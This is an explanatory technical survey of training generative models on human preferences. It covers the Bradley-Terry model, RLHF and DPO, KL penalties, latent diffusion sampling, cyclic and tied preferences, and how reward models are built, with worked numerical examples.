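# Training on human preferences with Bradley-Terry rewards and direct preference optimisation, from language models to latent diffusion models

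## Language models, latent diffusion models and training on preferences

Training on human preferences adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, using people's judgements about which of its outputs is better. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the one they prefer. The two outputs and the mark form a preference pair, and training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones.

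There are two main ways to train a language model on preference pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate network, the reward model, to the pairs and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs with a classification loss, without a reward model. Both usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

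The revised survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) counted research papers as of January 2026 and found that 93.5% of alignment studies dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models, the family behind most image generators. Adapting the methods from language models to latent diffusion models takes more than swapping the network, because the formulas contain a quantity that is easy to compute for a language model but not for a latent diffusion model.

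### Why people compare outputs instead of writing or grading them

The simplest way to improve a model is to collect good examples and train the model to imitate them by making them more probable. But imitation also reproduces the faults in the data, in proportion to how often they occur. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception, but if it imitated people faithfully, it would assert the misconception in half of its answers about it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, add that the imitation objective treats an invented fact much as it treats a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones.

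Their experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with the original posters' own summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large that had only imitated the human summaries won 43%. The models trained on feedback won partly because they wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their win rate by only about five percentage points.

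Imitation also needs someone who can produce the example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. Demonstrating the backflip by steering the robot's joints would have been hard, but anyone can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. Similarly, many people can choose the better of two images without being able to paint either.

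That leaves grades. Why not have people score each output from 1 to 5? Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, answer that it is hard to write a grading standard that all annotators accept and can follow. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, put a number on this in a small study. Eight people graded how well ten captions fitted their images. On one caption three people gave a 1, three gave a 2 and two gave a 5. To compare grades with choices, the researchers turned each person's grades into orderings (leaving out ties) and measured how often two people agreed:

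| Task | Average agreement between two raters | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one caption from 1 to 5 | 0.85 | 10.2 seconds |
| Choose between two image-caption pairs | 0.95 | 9.5 seconds |
| Choose between two captions for one image | 0.90 | 9.5 seconds |

The 0.95 overstates how well people agree on comparisons, because many of those pairs were far apart in quality, by an average of 2.57 points in the original dataset's ratings. The 0.90 is a better guide because its pairs were only 1.16 points apart. The graded captions differed by more, about 1.4 points on average by the same ratings, yet people agreed on them less often. With eight raters and ten questions per task, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Comparisons saved negligible time, though they involve more reading.

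Language models used as judges show the same pattern. *MENLO* (2025) studied how native-like model answers sound in 47 languages. Its judges that saw two answers side by side were up to 18 percentage points better at picking the preferred one than those that graded each answer alone.

Comparisons also have faults. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that they magnify small differences in tone or style, and that they can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Comparisons also measure something partly different from grades. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers one at a time and also in pairs, and the two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they can see a second answer. A model trained on comparisons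 therefore learns what wins side by side, which is not always what a user who sees only one answer would value.

### The probability of a finished answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in everything written so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Write x for the prompt and y for the finished answer, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and so its logarithm is a sum:

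$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "What colour is the sky?" and the answer has three tokens: "light", "blue" and a marker that ends the answer. The model assigns "light" a probability of 0.2, "blue" a probability of 0.9 given "light", and the end marker a probability of 0.8 given both. The probability of the answer is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities add up to −1.61 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.94, and the exponential of −1.94 is 0.144.

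This figure is the exact probability that the model, sampling from its own distribution, would write that answer. It also takes little compute to calculate. As Xiao and Zhu describe, each next-token distribution depends only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over a stored answer gives all of them. The answer can come from the model itself, a person or another model.

Each extra token adds a zero or negative term to an answer's log-probability, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

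### Fine-tuning, the policy and the reference model

Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches a model to continue text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer questions. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and adjust the model to raise $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for those answers. The loss covers only the answer's tokens. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, the prompt tells the model to square the number 2, and the loss is computed only on the answer, "The result is 4". Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, with the limits described above, but it produces a competent starting point for preference training.

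The literature calls the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi$ is the probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Training also uses a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The two are identical when training starts.

Why keep the old model around? Because a policy that chases a learned score without restraint can wander off to outputs on which nobody ever checked the score, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Both procedures therefore penalise distance from the reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

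$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Take the misconception again and pretend that only two answers exist, the correct one and the mistaken one. The reference model gives each 0.5. After some training the policy gives the correct answer 0.8 and the mistaken one 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.8 \log \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

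If the policy moves further, to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises to 0.637. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also not symmetric, and swapping the two models in the first case gives 0.223.

The penalty is largest when the policy often produces outputs that are improbable under the reference model. Suppose the reference model had given the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. Even a policy that gave each of the two answers a probability of 0.5 would then have a divergence of 1.61, more than eight times the 0.193 above.

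There are far too many possible answers to sum over, so one estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which takes one pass through each model per answer. The number β, which appears throughout the later formulas, sets the penalty for a given amount of divergence.

### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

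A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image is left. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into a compressed space. Their design has five parts.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a small array of numbers called the latent, and a decoder network, which turns a latent back into pixels. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open text-to-image model, takes an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. It shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values per position, which leaves 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. The developers train the autoencoder separately, before the diffusion model, so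 one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models. The loss is lower for reconstructions that look right and have realistic local texture, and a mild regularisation stops the latents from spreading too widely.

**Adding noise.** Write $z_0$ for the clean latent of a training image. To make a noisy version at noise level t, draw an array ε of the same shape from a standard normal distribution and mix the two:

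$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed list of numbers that falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, T, where hardly any image remains. (*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses $\bar\alpha$ for the square root of this quantity.) We can add noise to an image to reach any level in one step, without passing through the levels below it, and this part involves no learning.

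**The denoiser.** This is the network that does learn. It receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt, which a text encoder has turned into vectors, and it predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over training images, noise levels and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\, x,\, \varepsilon,\, t}\left[\, \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

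Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, with parameters θ. Suppose one of the 16,384 numbers has a clean value of 1.0, the noise is −0.5, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, so that the mixing weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the denoiser predicts noise of −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. This prediction also gives an estimate of the clean value, (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.925, which is close to the true 1.0.

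**Sampling.** To generate an image, one draws pure noise $z_T$ and works downwards. At every step the denoiser estimates the noise, the sampler subtracts part of it, and a little fresh noise goes back in:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x)\right) + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon'$$

Here, $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t / \bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $\sigma_t$ is a fixed noise size, and ε′ is a new random draw. The trajectory is the series of latents from $z_T$ down to $z_0$.

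Under heavy noise, jumping straight to the guess at the clean latent would produce a blurry image. As Lai and colleagues explain, even a perfect denoiser can only predict the average of all the clean latents that might lie behind a noisy one, and heavy noise leaves a great many images possible. Small steps let the sampler settle the layout first and the detail later. This is slow because the original method needs about 1,000 steps, run in sequence, although newer solvers need far fewer.

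The decoder turns the finished $z_0$ into pixels in a single pass. Since it played no part in training the denoiser, a small error in the latent may be visible in the image. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) attributes a loss of fine detail to training the denoiser without the decoder. Adding a training term built from the decoder's internal features improved FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, by 6% to 20%. The separation also matters for preference training, because people judge the pixels while training adjusts the denoiser, which works on latents.

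Many newer image models use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. In its most common form, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between image and noise, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$ with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, $\varepsilon - z_0$. Sampling follows the predicted velocity back from noise to image. It usually adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the image.

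Both kinds of model commonly use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. During training the developers replace the prompt with an empty one (∅) in a fraction of the steps, so that one network learns to denoise with and without a prompt. At sampling time the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

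With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values usually give images that fit the prompt better and vary less. If the prediction for one number is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, w = 3 makes it 0.5, which neither run produced. With guidance, the images that users see and annotators compare therefore come from a slightly different distribution than the one the denoiser learned.

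### What each model can supply

A language model being trained on a stored answer can give the answer's exact log-probability, which is −1.94 for "light blue". For a stored latent, the denoiser gives a squared error, such as the 0.01 above, which depends on the chosen noise level and the noise drawn. This error is not the latent's log-probability, which would have to account for every trajectory that could have ended at that latent and would require far too much computation at each training step.

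Language models and latent diffusion models can both generate as many outputs as needed for comparison. But the KL penalty in RLHF and the loss in DPO both contain $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which a language model computes as it generates a sample. A latent diffusion model provides only the sample and a denoising error.

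## Turning comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose people compare three answers to the same prompt, two at a time. Answer A beats B in 8 of 12 comparisons, B beats C in 9 of 12, and A beats C in 12 of 14. The Bradley-Terry model turns these 38 comparisons into one score per answer, and the scores of any two answers give the probability that one beats the other.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of arriving at it, from theories of choice in psychology to the British playground game of conkers.

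### The formula in two forms

In Zermelo's form, each answer has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

The symbol ≻ means "beats". Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit the example exactly. A beats B with probability 6/9, or 8/12, B beats C with probability 3/4, or 9/12, and A beats C with probability 6/7, or 12/14.

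Machine learning mostly uses a second form, in which the score r is the natural logarithm of the strength:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The scores of A, B and C are then 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The logistic function σ converts a score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%.

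Under this model, odds multiply. A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, so A must beat C at 6 to 1, as it does here. If A had won only 10 of its 14 comparisons with C, no strengths could have matched all three results exactly. Hamilton and colleagues show that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model.

### Finding the scores

Treat the comparisons as independent. The probability of the whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the single verdicts. The best scores are those that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

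$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. If A, B and C had equal scores, each recorded outcome would have a probability of one half and add log 2 = 0.693 to the loss. The scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0 lower the average loss per comparison to 0.530, which is as low as it can go on these data because the raters disagreed.

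If the current scores give a verdict probability p, a step of gradient descent on the loss raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − p. With the scores above, another win for A over C would move them by 0.14 units, and an upset by C would move them by 0.86. These changes cancel when every answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A's expected number is 12 × 2/3 + 14 × 6/7 = 20, and it won 20 times.

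Zermelo also gave a recipe for finding the strengths. Start with any positive numbers and repeatedly replace each strength with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij} / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Starting from equal strengths, the example reaches a ratio of 4.0 to 2.8 to 1 after one round and 5.6 to 3.1 to 1 after three, on its way to 6 to 3 to 1. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that this procedure always converges but can be slow, and that a variant by Newman is usually much faster.

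### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.79, 101.10 and 100 would fit the example just as well as 1.79, 1.10 and 0. A convention, such as setting C's score to 0 or making the scores sum to zero, can remove the ambiguity but adds no information about quality.

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. We therefore can't conclude that an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. DPO uses this freedom, because a reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels from its loss.

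A finite estimate may also fail to exist. If A had won all 26 of its comparisons, raising its score would always improve the fit, so the best score would be infinite. A finite estimate exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten some answer in the other. Ford proved this in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition. Adding a small penalty on large scores guarantees a finite solution even when the data don't meet it.

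Preference datasets for language models often have only one comparison per prompt, which never meets Ford's condition. Developers therefore train one neural network to score the answers to all prompts, so that what it learns from one comparison also informs its scores for other prompts.

### Full rankings and Gaussian noise

Sometimes a rater puts several answers in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices: pick the best answer, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. At each stage an answer's chance is its share of the remaining strength. For k answers listed from best to worst,

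$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r(x, y_j)}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{k} e^{r(x, y_\ell)}}.$$

If A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. The probabilities of the three orders in which A comes before B add up to 2/3, the same probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for A beating B.

The Plackett-Luce extension assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same when other answers are added. This is doubtful when some answers are near-copies of each other. If raters split evenly between a poem and an essay, adding a second, almost identical essay should mostly divide the essay's supporters, but Plackett-Luce gives each of the three answers a third of the first choices.

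Louis Thurstone had proposed a different model in 1927. In his account, a rater perceives each answer's quality with some random error and picks the answer that seems better at that moment. Thurstone took the errors to be Gaussian, which gives

$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)}{\sqrt{2}\, s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the size of the error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, which is skewed and has a longer upper tail, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, the Gaussian arises if a perception averages many small stimuli and the Gumbel can arise if it is the largest of them.

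The choice between Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry rarely matters much. If we fit both to the same results for A against B and B against C, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 86.5% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 85.7%. Telling these predictions apart would take thousands of comparisons. Thurstone's model can be more convenient when the errors are close to Gaussian, and one method for scoring noisy latents relies on it.

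### Circular preferences

Now keep the first two results of the example but reverse the third, so that C beats A in 12 of 14. The results now form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The best fit puts C at 0, B at −0.08 and A at −0.51:

| Outcome | Observed frequency | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B beats C | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| C beats A | 0.86 | 0.62 |

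The fit gives the higher score to the less often preferred item in two of the three pairs. Its average loss is 0.674, only slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, while using each pair's observed frequency as the prediction would give 0.530.

The fitted scores also depend on how often people compared each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities with the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the circular example, the fitted order is C, B, A. If raters had compared A with B and B with C ten times as often, with the same win rates, the order would have been A, B, C.

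A group's preferences can be circular even when each rater's are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. If one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The paper proves that, apart from exact ties, some set of scores can match the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. This holds for any function of the scores, not just the logistic one.

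Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle in the raters' majority votes approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The theorem assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random from a distribution with the same formula as Plackett-Luce. In a large enough population, however, rankings drawn this way obey Bradley-Terry exactly. The cycles come from taking majority votes among a limited number of raters, so the theorem is better evidence about small panels than about people in general.

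The evidence is more direct for language models, which developers often use in place of human raters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose repeatedly between jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. If a model's preferences follow a single scale, and it usually chooses A over B and B over C, then it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule by more than random noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. In one dilemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

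#### Models that allow cycles

One could train a network to read both answers together and predict the winner. This can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K answers takes about K² runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a general preference model, which processes each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a single score. With two coordinates (a, b) per answer, the log-odds that i beats j are

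$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the answers flips the sign, as it should. If every b equals 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise the formula can represent circular preferences. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.69) for B and (−1.58, −1.79) for C reproduce the circular example. Larger sets of answers may need more coordinates.

On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to be cyclic, their model always picked the right winner, while Bradley-Terry did so 50% to 63% of the time. This test favours their model by design, because no list of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vectors raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a base model of 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with one of 8 billion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*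 (2026) extends the idea by explicitly splitting preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part.

If the preferences are circular, what should the trained model aim for? There is no best answer to move towards. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)$$

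The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the circular example, it answers A 32% of the time, B 46% and C 22%, and each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture. In the original example, it always answers A, which beats both of the others. Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty or exact ties, the solution mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others, so a cycle among lower-ranked answers does not cause mixing if one answer beats them all.

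### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers commonly throw away pairs that people judged to be about the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar answers before DPO training. This wastes judgements people have already made, since a tie indicates that the two scores should be close.

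Two extensions from around 1970 give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper assumed that a rater can't perceive differences below some threshold, which leads to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \nu \gamma_j}.$$

Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + 2\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i \gamma_j}}.$$

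In both formulas, ν controls how common ties are, and whatever probability the two wins leave over goes to the tie. Chen and colleagues set ν so that equally good answers tie half the time, which means 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. Here are the results for A and B, with strengths of 6 and 3:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.67 | none | 0.33 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
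| Davidson | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Davidson's version keeps A's wins at twice B's, as in Bradley-Terry. Under Rao-Kupper they are 2.8 times as frequent.

Chen and colleagues tested both in DPO training, on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. Giving ordinary DPO nearly tied pairs with one answer marked as the winner made the results worse. The versions with explicit ties could use the same pairs without that loss. So discarding ties is sensible with plain Bradley-Terry, but labelling them as ties is an alternative.

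### Raters who disagree

A single set of scores also treats disagreement between people as noise. If half the raters like jokes and pick the funnier of two answers 90% of the time, while the other half pick it 10% of the time, the funnier answer wins 50% of comparisons overall. Bradley-Terry then gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if no rater had a preference between them.

A mixture model gives each group its own scores and averages the groups' winning probabilities, weighted by group size. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures to their data, including human choices in the moral dilemmas. The mixture fitted to the human data used the equivalent of 2.6 separate orderings. But in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the mixture put almost all its weight on one ordering. So several hidden orderings can't fully explain the inconsistencies that Chawla and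 colleagues found in the language models.

It can be impossible to recover the groups of raters from pairwise choices alone. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a proof that pairwise choices do not identify these groups and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Fang and colleagues describe a special case in which two groups are almost always identifiable if there are at least five items and raters have compared every pair. Few prompts in a preference dataset have that many answers and comparisons.

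Another remedy gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposed this to account for "hidden context", such as facts about the rater that the data do not record. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the network gives every answer a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds one drawn for the second:

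$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x, y_w) \sum_{s' < s} p(s' \mid x, y_l)$$

An answer that gets a 5 from half the raters and a 1 from the other half wins half its comparisons with an answer that always gets a 3. A single score would make the two answers equal, but the distributions of their ratings show that raters disagree about the first.

The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model with 27 billion. But the two started from different language models, and the Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the benchmarks. The distributions describe disagreement more fully, but these results don't show that they predict choices better.

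### Reading strength of preference from frequency

A's lead of 1.79 over C comes entirely from winning 12 of 14 comparisons, which don't record how much better raters found A. If every rater found A slightly better than C, A would win every time and its estimated lead would be infinite. If two thirds of raters found A far better than B and the rest found B slightly better, A's estimated lead over B would be only 0.69.

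Careless choices distort the score gaps too. If raters pick at random in a fifth of comparisons, a true winning probability of 0.857 appears as 0.786, and the estimated gap shrinks from 1.79 to 1.30. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by adding a probability of random choice to their model.

One remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no middle option. He adds that almost everyone reduces such answers to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

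*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a different kind of label, marking answers as good, normal or bad. This raised the average over three of its benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered results on the fourth. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model prefers the right answer, so they barely test whether the gaps between its scores are the right size.

### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

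Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice despite these faults, partly because it can be fitted with little data. Fang and colleagues point out that n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate winning probabilities, while Bradley-Terry needs only n − 1 numbers. For ten answers, that is 9 numbers instead of 45 probabilities. With few comparisons per answer, the simpler model may predict better even if its assumptions are slightly wrong.

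For many uses, such as choosing the best of several finished answers, only the order of the scores matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, and show that Bradley-Terry can do so. The same argument implies that Bradley-Terry isn't essential, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. Order is not quite enough for RLHF, because the size of a reward determines how much KL divergence is worth incurring to obtain it.

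Developers can also collect data that fit the model by construction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate distributions, as when a strong model writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. These scores fit the comparisons perfectly, but they reward any habit of the strong model, good or bad.

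The richer preference models have not yet clearly produced better language models than Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues used their general preference model and a Bradley-Terry model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model, with two training methods and two sizes of preference model. After three rounds, the language models trained with the general preference model had higher win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark in all four settings, but they also gave longer answers. After a correction for length, those trained with Bradley-Terry had higher win rates in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points.

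## Collecting preferences and training a reward model

The reward model in RLHF is usually a language model altered to output a score instead of text. The first step in building one is to collect preference pairs.

### Collecting the pairs

The work starts with prompts, which should resemble the tasks that the finished model will face. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, gives about a million prompts as an example budget for preference training, and adds that the number varies widely. Public datasets are smaller. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, examined three:

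| Dataset | Pairs | Usable pairs | Average length of preferred answer | Average length of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 tokens | 624 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 tokens | 373 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 tokens | 73 tokens |

The usable pairs exclude those with missing, empty or garbled answers.

Next, developers sample two or more answers to each prompt. The best source is the model they are about to train, since the reward model will score that model's answers. The Manning edition of Lambert's book names the need for answers from this model and the cost of collection as the two main difficulties with preference data. Rejected answers can also come from earlier versions of the model, generators built to produce bad answers, or human writers, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

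Preference labels are unreliable when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton calculate the size of this effect in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of their ICLR 2025 paper. Their simulated rater is right more often when the quality gap is larger. In one setting, 67.5% of the labels are correct. Doubling either the spread in quality between answers or the rater's ability to tell them apart raises this to 77.8%.

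Raters need instructions. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* reproduces a well-known set written for a language model acting as judge, and most of it would suit human raters too. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore the answers' length and order, and declare a tie if neither is better. Some projects collect more than one comparison per prompt. Raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

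A strong language model can replace the human raters at much lower cost. Lambert advises setting its sampling temperature to 0 to make its judgements less variable. Developers can also show it each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where its choice changes. This filters out bias towards the first answer, but the reward model will still learn any bias that is consistent across both orders.

In the small caption study described earlier, raters agreed on 90% of the closer pairs. Sun and colleagues consider label error rates from 5% to 38% realistic. If two raters made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 90% of pairs at a 5% error rate and about 53% at a 38% error rate.

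Before training, developers set aside some of the data as a test set. They should hold out whole prompts rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same prompt share answers, and a reward model that memorised an answer during training would get an inflated test score.

### Replacing the output layer

The last layer of a language model converts the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and add one that outputs a single number:

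$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, the only position where the network has processed the whole text, and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that h has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

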